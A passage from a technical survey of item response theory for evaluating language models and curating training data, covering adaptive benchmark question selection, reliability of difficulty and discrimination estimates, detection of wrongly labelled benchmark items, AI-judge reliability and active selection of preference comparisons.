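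Marginal maximum likelihood estimates difficulty and discrimination by averaging over an assumed distribution of abilities, usually a normal curve. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible sets of parameters instead of computing a single best one. This shows how uncertain the estimates are, but *Variational Item Response Theory* (2020) notes that the computation required grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters. Variational inference is faster because it approximates the distribution of plausible values with a simpler one.

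With few respondents, the fit also needs priors, which are assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this by splitting their language models into two halves, fitting each half separately, and selecting the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in one half. Without priors, those prompts kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other half on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests. With priors on the item parameters, the figures were 68% and 76%.

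The last step is to check the fit on held-out data. One way is to hide individual entries of the matrix and predict them. Zhou and colleagues predicted 80% of hidden outcomes correctly with their own method and 72% with a conventional maximum likelihood fit. Hiding whole respondents is a stricter test, and it matches the usual purpose of assessing a new model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues hid a quarter of their models in each of 20 random splits, chose prompts using the rest, then tested how well results on those prompts predicted the hidden models' full scores.

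### Choosing questions for each model

Benchmark designers have used these estimates mainly to test models with fewer questions. An early example, *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024), grouped questions with similar item parameters and took one representative from each group. It gave every model the same 100 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 multiple-choice questions and estimated accuracy on the full set to within about 2%.

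Hofmann and colleagues instead chose questions according to the language model being tested. They fitted a separate two-parameter model to each of six benchmarks, using results from 102 language models. Fits with several abilities, or with one ability for all six benchmarks, worked less well. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, gives every language model the same first question, estimates its ability from the answer, and then picks the unused question with the highest Fisher information at that ability. It repeats this until it reaches the question limit. Stronger models therefore soon get harder questions than weaker ones.

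The method was tested on six other language models during pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. The tests used between 61 and 94 checkpoints (copies saved during pretraining) for each model and produced more than 13 million evaluations of single questions.

The validity test ranked models by their results on one benchmark and compared the ranks with those on another benchmark of the same ability, for example ARC Challenge and MMLU for knowledge and reasoning. The noise measure was the sum of the sizes of all the rises and falls in a training curve, divided by the curve's net change, so a steadily rising curve scores about 1. Two simpler methods, used for comparison, both chose questions at random. One computed accuracy, and the other converted the results into an ability estimate.

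| Measure (lower is better) | Method | 10 questions | 50 questions | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between ranks | Random questions, accuracy | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 |
| | Random questions, ability | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.6 |
| | Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| Noise in training curve | Random questions, accuracy | 29.0 | 19.1 | 19.8 |
| | Random questions, ability | 18.2 | 15.7 | 17.8 |
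| | Fluid Benchmarking | 10.7 | 6.5 | 6.1 |

With 100 questions, the ability scale alone reduces the distance between ranks by 6.3 places, and adaptive choice reduces it by a further 1.9. The ability scale reduces noise by 2.0, and adaptive choice reduces it by 11.7. Most of the gain in validity therefore comes from weighting answers by difficulty and discrimination, while most of the gain in stability comes from asking questions at the right level. With 500 questions, the methods differ little in validity (9.1, 8.4 and 8.3), but Fluid Benchmarking still has less than half the noise of either alternative.

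A fixed selection is less stable. The 100 questions from *tinyBenchmarks* had a noise score of 30.5, worse than that of 100 random questions. Hofmann and colleagues also simulated a model whose ability rises throughout training. As it improved, the most informative questions in HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, changed from very easy to very difficult. When they stopped each test as soon as the ability estimate was precise enough, one model needed about 20 HellaSwag questions early in training and more than 80 midway through.

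Zhou and colleagues show why choosing questions by discrimination alone works poorly. Their method, PSN-IRT, uses one small neural network to estimate each language model's ability and another to estimate each question's discrimination a, difficulty b, and minimum and maximum chances of success. They fitted it to 12 models and 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks, then used selected questions to rank the strong models and compared the rankings with human preferences. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair. The 1,000 questions with the highest Fisher information gave a τ of 0.90, compared with 0.24 for all the questions. The 1,000 with the highest discrimination gave only 0.38. They separated strong models from weak ones, but the strong models all got the same score on them.

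The increase from 0.24 to 0.90 looks less decisive as a count of pairs. The values are consistent with a comparison of seven models, which form 21 pairs. If so, the ranking from the full set of questions matched the human judges' order on 13 pairs, and the ranking from the selected questions matched it on 20.

On safety benchmarks, careful selection helps most when only a few prompts can be used. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that ten adaptively chosen prompts estimated the full score with 18–34% less error than ten random prompts on three benchmarks. With 50 prompts, random choice did as well or better on five of eight benchmarks. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) chose 6 of the 5,694 prompts in AIR-Bench 2024 and got a rank correlation of 0.91 with the full results, compared with 0.73 for 6 random prompts. The advantage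 was gone by about 50 prompts. On SafetyBench, random choice did better at the largest size they tried, with a correlation of 0.97 compared with 0.82.

### How far the estimates can be trusted

The number of respondents limits the precision of a and b. For an item with a = 1 and b = 0, answered by respondents whose known abilities follow a normal curve, Fisher information gives these approximate standard errors:

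| Respondents | Error in a | Error in b |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

These figures are optimistic, since real abilities are unknown and many items are far too easy or too hard for most respondents. Halving the error takes four times as many respondents. Takayama and Shimizu found that error fell at the same rate in simulations with up to 1,000 respondents.

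Selecting the items with the highest estimated discrimination makes the errors worse, because it favors overestimates. Suppose 500 items all have a true discrimination of 1, and 100 respondents answer each. The 25 highest estimates will average about 1.5 by chance. This is why the estimated discrimination of highly discriminating prompts fell so much when Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked them on the other half of their models. The more candidates a developer searches, the more error inflates the highest estimates.

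In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested how well four estimation tools recover known parameters from response matrices in 18,000 simulated conditions. They generated the matrices using realistic item parameters and ability distributions from six language model benchmarks. The classical tools could become unworkable on large benchmarks. The tools that did work at that size could give unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few models or when abilities were not normally distributed. Language models' abilities often form clusters, for example because many developers start from the same few base models.

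*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) adds uncertainty estimates to PSN-IRT, fitted to the responses of 12 language models to 29,309 questions. Each question therefore has at most 12 right-or-wrong outcomes from which to estimate four parameters. The method could confidently identify the better model in only 2 of the 66 pairs of models.

He then calculated each question's Fisher information both from the best single estimate of its difficulty and as an average over all plausible difficulties. At the median ability, 44% of questions had almost no information by the first method, but almost none did by the second. This is because a question whose estimated difficulty is far from the model's ability may have a true difficulty close to it. The rank correlation between the two measures was +0.28 at a fairly low ability and −0.40 at a fairly high one, where questions that ranked higher by one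 measure tended to rank lower by the other.

Neither measure reliably beat random choice at recovering the ranking from the full set of questions. This does not directly contradict Zhou and colleagues, because they compared their rankings with human preferences. Mandujano Reyes attributes the result to the full-set ranking, which came from the same fitted model and was easy to recover from any reasonable subset. Still, the evidence for the benefit comes from only one comparison, of seven models.

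Difficulty estimates become very stable with enough respondents. Paquin and Jain fitted the two-parameter model to 1,000 language models' answers to all 14,042 MMLU questions. They then split the models at random into two groups of 500 and fitted each separately, and the two sets of difficulties had a correlation of 0.992. However, the 1,000 entries included only 869 distinct checkpoints and 50 combinations of base model family and size. Paquin and Jain consider the duplication harmless for item parameters. But a random split puts closely related models in both groups, so the correlation is better evidence that difficulties would hold for another sample of the same families than for a new kind of model. It also doesn't measure the stability of discrimination estimates.

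Discrimination was much less stable than difficulty in a study across languages. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 language models translated versions of the same questions, using 11 languages for a set of school mathematics problems and 7 for a version of MMLU. On both benchmarks, the average rank correlation between pairs of languages was just under 0.5 for difficulty and about 0.1 for discrimination. When they estimated the parameters within one language on separate halves of the models, the estimates agreed well, so estimation error alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

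Dhar and colleagues also kept the more informative half of the questions and tested how well accuracy on that half ranked unseen models. On MMLU, selection with the Rasch model reproduced the full ranking within a language almost perfectly, while selection with the two-parameter formula gave a correlation of 0.83. On the mathematics problems the difference was small. Hofmann and colleagues had better results with discrimination, but they used it both to choose questions and to weight the answers, and they chose new questions for each model. Dhar and colleagues chose one subset at a fixed ability and counted all correct answers equally. In their tests across languages, selecting by average accuracy did about as well as the Rasch model, so a developer who needs only difficulty may gain little from fitting an item response model.

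An item with zero discrimination has no defined difficulty, and when discrimination is close to zero, the estimate of the difficulty b is unstable. In Takayama and Shimizu's fit of MMLU, estimated discrimination was zero for 121 of 270 high school mathematics questions and 58 of 100 college mathematics questions, but only 5 of 193 questions in high school government and politics. The mathematics questions were hard for most of the models in the sample, so these zeros may be due as much to the sample as to the questions. Spagliardi and colleagues also warn that item parameters depend on the group of models used to estimate them and are not intrinsic properties of the items.

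### What changes for training prompts

Unlike benchmark questions, new training prompts have no record of past answers, and collecting one takes a lot of computation. If 100 language models each answer 100,000 prompts once, the developer must generate and check 10 million answers. Bae and colleagues, who filter prompts by the current model's pass rate, sample 256 answers per training step, so 10 million answers would be enough for about 39,000 of their steps.

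Not every model has to answer every prompt, since item response theory can place models on a common scale even when they have answered different prompts. If 20 models answer each prompt, the number of responses to collect falls by four fifths, but under the assumptions of the table above, the standard errors rise to about 0.6 for a and 0.5 for b. Errors of this size still allow prompts to be sorted roughly by difficulty, but they are too large to distinguish a discrimination of 1 from one of 1.5.

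The benchmark studies above did not test preference pairs, for which the respondents would be reward models. Reward models trained on the same preference data may share mistakes, in which case 20 of them provide much less evidence than 20 independent judges.

Related respondents also distort the ability scale. On MMLU's government and politics questions, Takayama and Shimizu found that many models derived from Mistral formed a separate band, with a different average probability of a correct answer from other models at the same estimated ability. Model families succeed on different questions, so a prompt may seem to discriminate well because it separates two families, even if no single model would find it easier as it improved. Checkpoints from one training run avoid this problem and resemble the learner more closely, but they are even less independent.

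#### Artificial crowds and prediction from text

An artificial crowd is a set of machine learning models that stand in for human respondents. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2019), in *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns*, compared item parameters fitted to human and machine responses, then used the machine-based parameters to select training data. They used variational inference because marginal maximum likelihood would not scale to larger datasets. Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, describe later work in which item parameters from a diverse group of language models correlated highly with human ones. For training a language model, the crowd's difficulty estimates are useful if they predict difficulty for the learner, even if they don't match human estimates. A crowd of unusual or very weak models may predict this poorly, even if its estimates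 are precise.

Predicting difficulty from a prompt's text takes less work than estimating it from responses. Brant and colleagues asked ten language models to rate 1,031 questions from ENEM, Brazil's national school exam, and compared the ratings with official difficulty parameters based on students' answers. The best models ranked the questions moderately well, but they systematically underestimated difficulty and did worse on questions with images. A model that solves a question easily may misjudge how hard others find it.

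Difficulty for language models is hard to predict from the text either way. Paquin and Jain used a language model to convert each MMLU question and its answer options into numbers, and from these predicted the difficulty they had estimated from responses. The predictions explained about 13% of the variance in difficulty on questions left out of the fit. The subject label alone explained 14%, and the two together 16%. The difficulties had a standard deviation of 2.24, so even the combined prediction only reduces the typical error to about 2.05. Ten responses to an item with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty matching the respondents' ability would give a standard error of about 0.7.

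Text did not help PSN-IRT either. When Zhou and colleagues replaced arbitrary question identifiers with representations of the text, accuracy on hidden outcomes fell from 80% to 78%. With identifiers, however, the developer must retrain the network to add a new question. Discrimination is probably even harder to predict, given how much it changed when Dhar and colleagues used translations of the same question. A text-based prediction can serve as a weak starting guess for a new prompt, but the first few responses should override it.

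#### Keeping the scale as the learner improves

Each prompt's information changes as the learner's ability rises. If b stays fixed, the developer can measure the learner's new ability and recalculate the information without re-estimating every prompt. To measure ability, the developer gives each new checkpoint a set of anchor items, which are prompts with known a and b that are kept out of training. They are kept out because practice on a prompt can raise its pass rate without raising ability. The same effect makes old difficulty estimates unreliable for prompts that the learner has already trained on.

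Anchors also connect separate fits. Suppose three anchor prompts have difficulties of 0, 1.5 and 2 on the old scale. A new fit with stronger respondents gives them −3, 0 and 1. The old scale is then 0.5 times the new one plus 1.5. A new prompt with b = 2 and a = 0.4 in the second fit therefore has b = 2.5 and a = 0.8 on the old scale. (Difficulties are multiplied by 0.5 before the shift, and discriminations divided by 0.5, so that predictions stay the same.)

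The conversion works only if the anchors have not changed. For anchors, Dhar and colleagues used the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages. After aligning the scales, they still found significant shifts relative to English in 48% of the other mathematics questions and 32% of the other MMLU questions. A developer could similarly discard any anchor that no longer lies on the common line.

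Shared respondents can link two sets of responses, just as shared items can. Takayama and Shimizu joined two collections of MMLU results through 22 language models that appeared in both. One collection recorded the probability a model gave to the correct option, and the other recorded whether its answer was right. The same models tended to receive higher ability estimates in the second collection. A change in the prompt format or the checker during training could likewise be mistaken for a change in ability.

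Anchors cannot extend the scale beyond the range of difficulty that the respondents' answers can measure. Hofmann and colleagues note that questions which none of their 102 models answered correctly effectively all receive the same maximum difficulty, and they recommend refitting regularly with newer models. If a developer's learner is stronger than every available respondent, the prompts that no respondent solved may include the most useful ones for the next stage of training. Only new answers, from the learner or from later models, can show which of those prompts are within reach.

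## Telling a hard item from a wrong label

A developer who keeps the items that models fail will also collect items with wrong labels. Suppose 3% of the labels in a set of preference pairs are wrong, and a reward model picks the truly better response 95% of the time, whether or not the label is right. It disagrees with the label on 4.85% of pairs because the model is wrong and on 2.85% because the label is wrong, so 37% of its apparent failures are labelling errors. This share rises as the model improves, reaching 75% for a reward model that is right 99% of the time.

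Ambiguous pairs, in which neither response is really better, add further failures, since any respondent will disagree with the label about half the time. One respondent's failures do not show which kind of pair caused them, but the pattern across respondents of different ability can. In this invented example, five reward models judge three preference pairs, and the figures are their chances of agreeing with the label:

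| Reward model | Ability θ | Hard pair, correct label | Ambiguous pair | Hard pair, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | −1 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| C | 0 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| D | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| E | 2 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

The curve for the correctly labelled pair rises late, the curve for the ambiguous pair stays flat, and the curve for the wrongly labelled pair falls. The results from reward models A and B look the same for all three pairs, so a developer who measured difficulty with a weak model could not tell them apart. A pair that is too hard for every respondent also gives a flat curve, so flatness alone does not prove that a pair is ambiguous.

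*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses correlations between questions to find flawed ones. It shows that if the Rasch model holds, language models that pass one question should be at least as likely to pass any other question as models that fail the first. It therefore flags questions whose correlations with the rest are unusually low or negative. Reviewers examined the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks and confirmed flaws in up to 84% of them. A valid question can also correlate negatively with the others if it depends on a different skill.

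Some of the flaws were in the automatic grader, which accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00" on one question. About 30 of the first 100 questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were invalid, more than 90% of them because of grading faults. A developer who trains on rewards from such a grader would see a low pass rate on an affected prompt and might mistake it for a hard one.

### Forcing the curve to rise or fall

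Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, test directly whether an item's curve rises or falls. They gave 20,986 items from seven benchmarks to 114 models, including six reward models. Four of the benchmarks (RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench) ask which response is better. The other three are multiple-choice tests: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and versions of GSM8K and MATH. To avoid near-duplicate models, they chose a set in which no two models' answer patterns correlated at 0.8 or more.

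They use the four-parameter model,

P = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b)),

where P is the chance that a model agrees with the label. As in the three-parameter model, c is the level that the weakest respondents approach. The new parameter d is the ceiling, the level that the strongest approach. For a correct label d should be close to 1. If it is far below 1, even very strong models reject the labelled answer.

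Land and Bikel first removed 1,822 items with tied, invalid or unanimous answers, which left 19,164. To keep wrong labels from distorting the ability scale, they estimated the models' abilities from only the 16,300 items that models with higher accuracy on other items were more likely to get right. Then they held the abilities fixed and fitted each of the 19,164 items separately.

Ranking items by their estimated ceiling, d, is difficult because most estimates are close to the extremes. More than 12,000 items had a ceiling above 0.999, too close together to rank usefully. The fit can also settle on a poor solution. For example, one wrongly labelled item received a ceiling of 0.73, although stronger models clearly agreed with its label less often than weaker ones did.

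So they fit every item twice more, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. With d = 1 the curve rises from c to 1. With d = 0 the formula becomes

P = cσ(−a(θ − b)),

which falls from c to 0. The score for the item is the average log-likelihood per respondent under the falling curve minus the same quantity under the rising curve. A positive score means that the falling curve explains the answers better.

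The first and last pairs in the table follow these two curves exactly, with c = 0.5, a = 2 and b = 1. Suppose reward models A and C agree with a label while B, D and E disagree. The probability of this pattern is 0.079 under the falling curve and 0.002 under the rising one. The falling curve makes the answers 38 times as probable, and the score is ln(38)/5, or about 0.73. (Land and Bikel also let a, b and c take their best values under each ceiling, which narrows the gap.)

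Of the 19,164 items, 874 had a positive score. The table compares this ranking with other methods by precision, the share of the highest-ranked items whose labels were wrong. It leaves out items on which either answer was defensible.

| Ranking method | Top 100 | Top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 0 against ceiling of 1 | 98% | 95% |
| Disagreement among the ten strongest models | 89% | 91.5% |
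| Supervised classifier using a, b, c and d | 93% | 90% |
| Lowest d in the item-by-item fit | 95% | 87% |
| GLAD (described below) | 94% | 81.5% |
| Disagreement among all models | 80% | 73.5% |
| Lowest a in the two-parameter model | 95% | 72.5% |

Counting how many of the ten strongest models reject a label works nearly as well in the top 200, so most of the signal comes from strong models rejecting the label. With 57 models, precision in the top 100 was still 97%, but it fell to 85% with 15 models and to 71% with 7, which is slightly worse than counting rejections. A developer with only a few reward models has little reason to fit the curves.

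The share of labels found to be wrong also depends on how they were judged. Nobody could recheck some 20,000 items by hand, so Land and Bikel used GPT-5.4 as an aggregator. It read strong models' arguments for the labelled answer and for the main alternative, then classed the label as correct, wrong or subjective. The 95% therefore measures agreement with another strong model. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 respondents left the ranking almost unchanged, which rules out direct circularity but not a bias it shares with the other respondents. Land and Bikel also read all the high-scoring items outside GPQA and found that the aggregator caught many real errors but sometimes classed a label as correct when "subjective" would have been fairer.

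### Where the wrong labels came from

The most common source of wrong labels was a mechanical rule for building the benchmark. To test whether style misleads reward models, RM-Bench pairs a short correct answer with a long answer that contains a planted error. In some pairs, the short answer was useless. For example, when the prompt asked for an escargot recipe, the preferred response was a one-sentence summary and the rejected response was a full recipe with measurements. In the hard chat section of RM-Bench, 32% of the fitted items had a positive score.

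Other errors came from older datasets. In one GSM8K problem, two neighbours each eat four apples a day, and the task is to find how many they eat together in 30 days. The multiple-choice version kept GSM8K's wrong answer, 150, and did not list the correct answer, 240, among its options.

The remaining items had no single best answer. In one, a carriage ride costs $15 for the first paid hour and "each hour after that is twice the cost". Three paid hours come to $75 if the later hours cost $30 each, or $105 if the price keeps doubling. Land and Bikel suggest that such items may still be usable as training data, where noise averages out over many examples, but make poor test questions. The section on reward gaps covers whether difficult pairs help or harm training.

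On the preference benchmarks, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a highly ranked reward model, agreed with the labels flagged as wrong 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel leave two explanations open. The model's 40 million training pairs, which came partly from public preference data, may have included benchmark items. Or its developers may have tuned their synthetic data and chosen among models in ways that favoured these benchmarks. The model's answers alone cannot show which explanation is right, and the training data for this version is not public. In either case, a reward model that has learned a dataset's labelling errors is a poor choice for finding them.

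### Estimating the labeller as well

The methods above take the label as given and ask whether it fits the answers. Another family of models treats the true label as unknown and estimates it together with the reliability of each labeller. An early example is GLAD, from 2009, which Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, designed for images labelled by online workers. The chance that labeller i labels image j correctly is

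P = σ(αᵢβⱼ),

where α is the labeller's expertise and 1/β is the difficulty of the image. A labeller with α = 0 guesses, and one with a negative α tends to give the opposite of the true label.

The algorithm alternates between two steps. It computes the probability of each possible true label from the current α and β, then uses those probabilities to adjust α and β so that the observed labels become more likely. For example, suppose two labellers with α = 0.5 choose A and one with α = 2 chooses B, on an image with β = 1. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the log-odds in favour of A are 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 = −1, so A has a probability of 27% even though most labellers chose it. In a test on 160 photographs of smiles, GLAD matched two certified experts on 78% of them, compared with 72% for majority vote. But GLAD treats an ambiguous image as an extremely difficult one, because even the best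 labeller's answer approaches a random guess as β approaches zero.

*Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to AI judges. It gives each judge a parameter that works like the annotator consistency κ in the section on information, and learns it from the judges' comparisons without any human labels. On a set of news summaries, the combined ranking had an average correlation of 0.505 with human scores, compared with 0.494 for a Bradley-Terry model that weights all judges equally. The gain is small, and the parameter mostly measures whether a judge is consistent with itself. It had a correlation of 0.90 with an absence of circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), and 0.72 with the judge's agreement with people.

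In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) test whether a judge is consistent separately from whether it agrees with humans. They first make trivial changes to the judge's instructions, such as typos and extra line breaks, and check that its ratings still measure the same thing. They compare the judge's ratings with human ratings only if it passes this check.

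A judge can also be consistent but too harsh. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared AI and human scores for essays from Brazil's national school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest 189 below. The usual correlation with human scores does not reveal this difference. Harshness cancels out when one judge scores both responses in a pair, but if different judges score them, it can create a reward gap between equally good responses. The judges also compressed the scale, on average scoring the weakest fifth of essays 62 points too high and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Such compression would shrink the reward gap between a good and a bad response and make the pair look harder than it is.

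AI graders, too, tend to give middling grades when an answer is hard to grade. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) used an item response model with 17 language models as the respondents and the student answers they graded as the items. On the hardest answers, the models' mistakes were increasingly grades of "partially correct". A middling grade may therefore mean that the answer was hard to grade rather than mediocre.

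### Error and lasting disagreement

Many preferences have no single right answer, but a reliability model assumes that there is one and treats departures from it as labeller error. Suppose 60% of people prefer a blunt reply to a gentle one, 40% prefer the reverse, and each person sticks to their preference 95% of the time. The blunt reply wins 59% of comparisons, as it would if everybody were nearly indifferent. A single-scale model would fit this as a small reward gap with a lot of noise, and might rate the 40% who prefer the gentle reply as poor labellers.

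Asking the same people twice shows whether each person is undecided or people fall into two settled groups. If everyone had a 59% chance of choosing the blunt reply, a person would give the same answer both times about 52% of the time. With two settled groups, a person would do so about 90% of the time. Developers who collect only one label per pair cannot run this check.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, build the distinction into the model. The log-odds that judge k prefers response i to response j are

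γₖ(μᵢ − μⱼ) + uₖ·(vᵢ − vⱼ).

The first term is the gap in consensus quality μ, multiplied by the judge's sensitivity γ to it. The second term covers lasting differences in preference, where v describes qualities of the responses that judges disagree about and u describes how much the judge likes or dislikes them.

In their example, one response to a coding request is correct but terse, and another is polished but contains a fatal bug. An expert prefers the correct response with probability 0.62, while two general-purpose judges each prefer it with probability 0.15. The correct response therefore wins only 31% of the pooled comparisons, and collecting more comparisons makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. Changing γ alone does not help, because all three judges are equally sensitive to the consensus. The full model shows that the expert differs systematically from the other judges,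 but its consensus still favours the buggy response, so someone has to decide whether the minority knows more or just has different taste.

Such disagreement can be common. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used items for which 100 people had judged whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. At least 80% of people agreed on only 179 of 1,000 items. A developer who treated the majority answer as the truth for the other 821 would count many reasonable labels as mistakes.

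### When strong respondents share a mistake

All these methods can fail when the strongest respondents make the same mistake. Suppose the label on a pair is correct, but reward models D and E both favor long responses and choose the one the label rejects. Agreement with the label then falls as ability rises, just as it does when the label is wrong, and no analysis of the respondents' answers can tell the two cases apart. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that without outside evidence, a consistent but biased majority looks the same as a correct one.

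Something like this may have happened on GPQA. Six of its 165 items had positive scores, apparently because weaker models guessed while stronger ones chose the same plausible wrong option. Land and Bikel counted all six as false alarms because they assumed the experts' answers were right. They conclude that a high score is reason to review an item but not enough to change its label.

AI judges often make the same mistakes. Kohli tested nine language models from seven families, and all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they still contradicted the human majority 9.1% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so together they gave about as much information as two independent judges. The Dawid-Skene method, an older way of estimating each labeller's error rates, did slightly worse than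 a simple majority vote (70.7% against 72.0%). Like GLAD, it assumes that labellers err independently once the true label is known. *CARE* (2026) drops this assumption and models hidden influences that affect all judges, such as a bias toward long or formal answers.

More accurate judges can make more correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared judges on 400 pairs from RewardBench. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Five smaller open-weight models averaged 66% accuracy, with an error correlation of 0.20. Adding these five models to a panel of six frontier judges raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. Weaker respondents are therefore useful for more than filling in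 the lower end of the ability scale, because their mistakes differ from those of strong respondents.

Hossain and colleagues recommend checking the judges against a small set of trusted labels. GLAD can use these labels directly by holding them fixed while it estimates everything else. The set should include some items on which all the strong judges agree with the existing label, because searching only the disagreements misses errors that the judges and the label share. At the rate Kohli found, a random sample of 100 unanimous verdicts would contain about nine mistakes.

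## Choosing which comparisons to have labelled

Before any labels exist, a developer can decide which comparisons are worth paying for. Active learning does this in a loop:

1. Draw a batch of prompts from the pool.
2. Generate several responses to each prompt.
3. Use the current reward model to predict the reward of each response and the uncertainty of that prediction.
4. Select the comparisons to label.
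5. Send them to the judge, who may be a person or an AI model.
6. Retrain the reward model on all the labels so far, and start again.

Studies vary a lot in how many comparisons they choose from and how many they have labelled. In each round, Shen and colleagues draw 500 prompts with ten responses each from one language model. That gives 45 pairs per prompt, or 22,500 possible comparisons, and the judge labels between 125 and 1,000 of them. *ActiveUltraFeedback* takes 64 prompts at a time. For each one, it collects a response from each of 30 language models and sends the judge one of the 435 possible pairs.

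Step 4 therefore involves choosing both which prompts get a label and which two responses to compare. In their experiments, Shen and colleagues select from a single pool of pairs across all prompts, so one prompt may get several labels while most get none. *ActiveUltraFeedback* gives every prompt exactly one label and chooses only which pair of responses to compare.

Liu and colleagues also describe a method that uses the D-optimal criterion to select comparisons and annotators together. For a near-even pair, an annotator with a consistency κ of 1 gives four times as much information as one with κ = 0.5, so the first annotator gives more information per dollar if they charge less than four times as much.

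### Ignorance and noise

A predicted preference of 50% can mean that the judge is indifferent, or that the reward model has not yet learned which response the judge prefers. More labels reduce the second kind of uncertainty but not the first. A single reward model gives only one score per response, so it cannot distinguish between the two.

The usual remedy is an ensemble, a set of reward models trained on the same labels from different random initial weights. The models tend to agree where the labels are enough to determine the score and to differ elsewhere, so the standard deviation of their scores estimates the uncertainty due to limited data.

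The ensemble in *ActiveUltraFeedback* consists of 20 small networks that all take the same features from Skywork-Reward V2 Qwen3 4B, an existing reward model whose weights stay fixed. Two penalties keep the networks' disagreement meaningful. The first keeps the scores close to zero on average. Adding a constant to every score doesn't affect Bradley-Terry training, so the networks' scores could otherwise drift apart without the networks disagreeing about any comparison. The second keeps each network close to its own starting weights, so that they do not all converge on the same solution.

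The estimate can still mislead. For example, if the shared features do not record whether a citation is real, all 20 networks may give similar but wrong scores. The method also computes uncertainty for each response separately. Suppose half the networks score two nearly identical responses at 4 and the other half score both at 0. Each response's score looks very uncertain, so the calculated interval for the reward gap is wide, even though every network calculates a gap of zero.

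### What each rule picks

Suppose an ensemble predicts these rewards for five responses to one prompt, with one standard deviation as the margin:

| Response | Predicted reward | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 ± 0.2 | 2.8 to 3.2 |
| 2 | 2.8 ± 0.2 | 2.6 to 3.0 |
| 3 | −0.5 ± 1.8 | −2.3 to 1.3 |
| 4 | −1.0 ± 2.0 | −3.0 to 1.0 |
| 5 | −2.0 ± 0.3 | −2.3 to −1.7 |

The rules disagree about which pair to label:

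| Rule | What it looks for | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| Label entropy | Predicted preference nearest 50% | 1 and 2 |
| Double Thompson sampling (DTS) | Two responses that could each be the best | 1 and 2 |
| MaxMinLCB | The safest candidate for best, and its closest rival | 1 and 2 |
| InfoMax | Widest range of plausible preferences | 3 and 4 |
| Remaining uncertainty | Uncertainty of the gap minus its predicted size | 3 and 4 |
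| Maximum difference | Largest predicted reward gap | 1 and 5 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest reward gap that is still plausible | 1 and 4 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) | A plausible best against a plausible worst | Usually 1 and 5 |

The two Thompson rules compare random values drawn from each response's range, so their choices vary from draw to draw. DeltaUCB picks response 4 rather than response 5 because response 4, although better on average, could be worse. Labelling a comparison with response 4 tests an uncertain response and probably also gives a clear contrast.

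D-optimal design is not in the table because it needs the responses' features as well as their scores. It favours comparisons that test combinations of features on which earlier labels provided little information.

The entropy of the policy (the language model in training) is also missing, because it ranks prompts rather than comparisons. One estimates it by sampling several answers to a prompt and averaging the negative log-probabilities the model gave them. A high value means the model's answers vary a lot. A request for a poem has high entropy, but a judge may like all the poems equally. The log-probability of an answer is also a sum over its words, so prompts that call for long answers tend to rank higher.

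### Learning what the judge prefers

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, made an early case for choosing prompts. They proved that random sampling can fail, using a pool in which every prompt but one tests only the first of two features. A developer who labels a small random sample will probably miss the exception, learn nothing about the second feature, and pick the wrong response on that prompt. With 10,000 prompts and 500 labels, the chance of this is at least 90%.

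The proof depends on measuring success by the worst prompt. In this example the developer loses about 9.2 units of reward on one prompt in 10,000, so the average loss per prompt is less than 0.001. A rare prompt may still matter a lot, for instance if it concerns a drug overdose, but the theorem does not show that random choice does badly on typical prompts.

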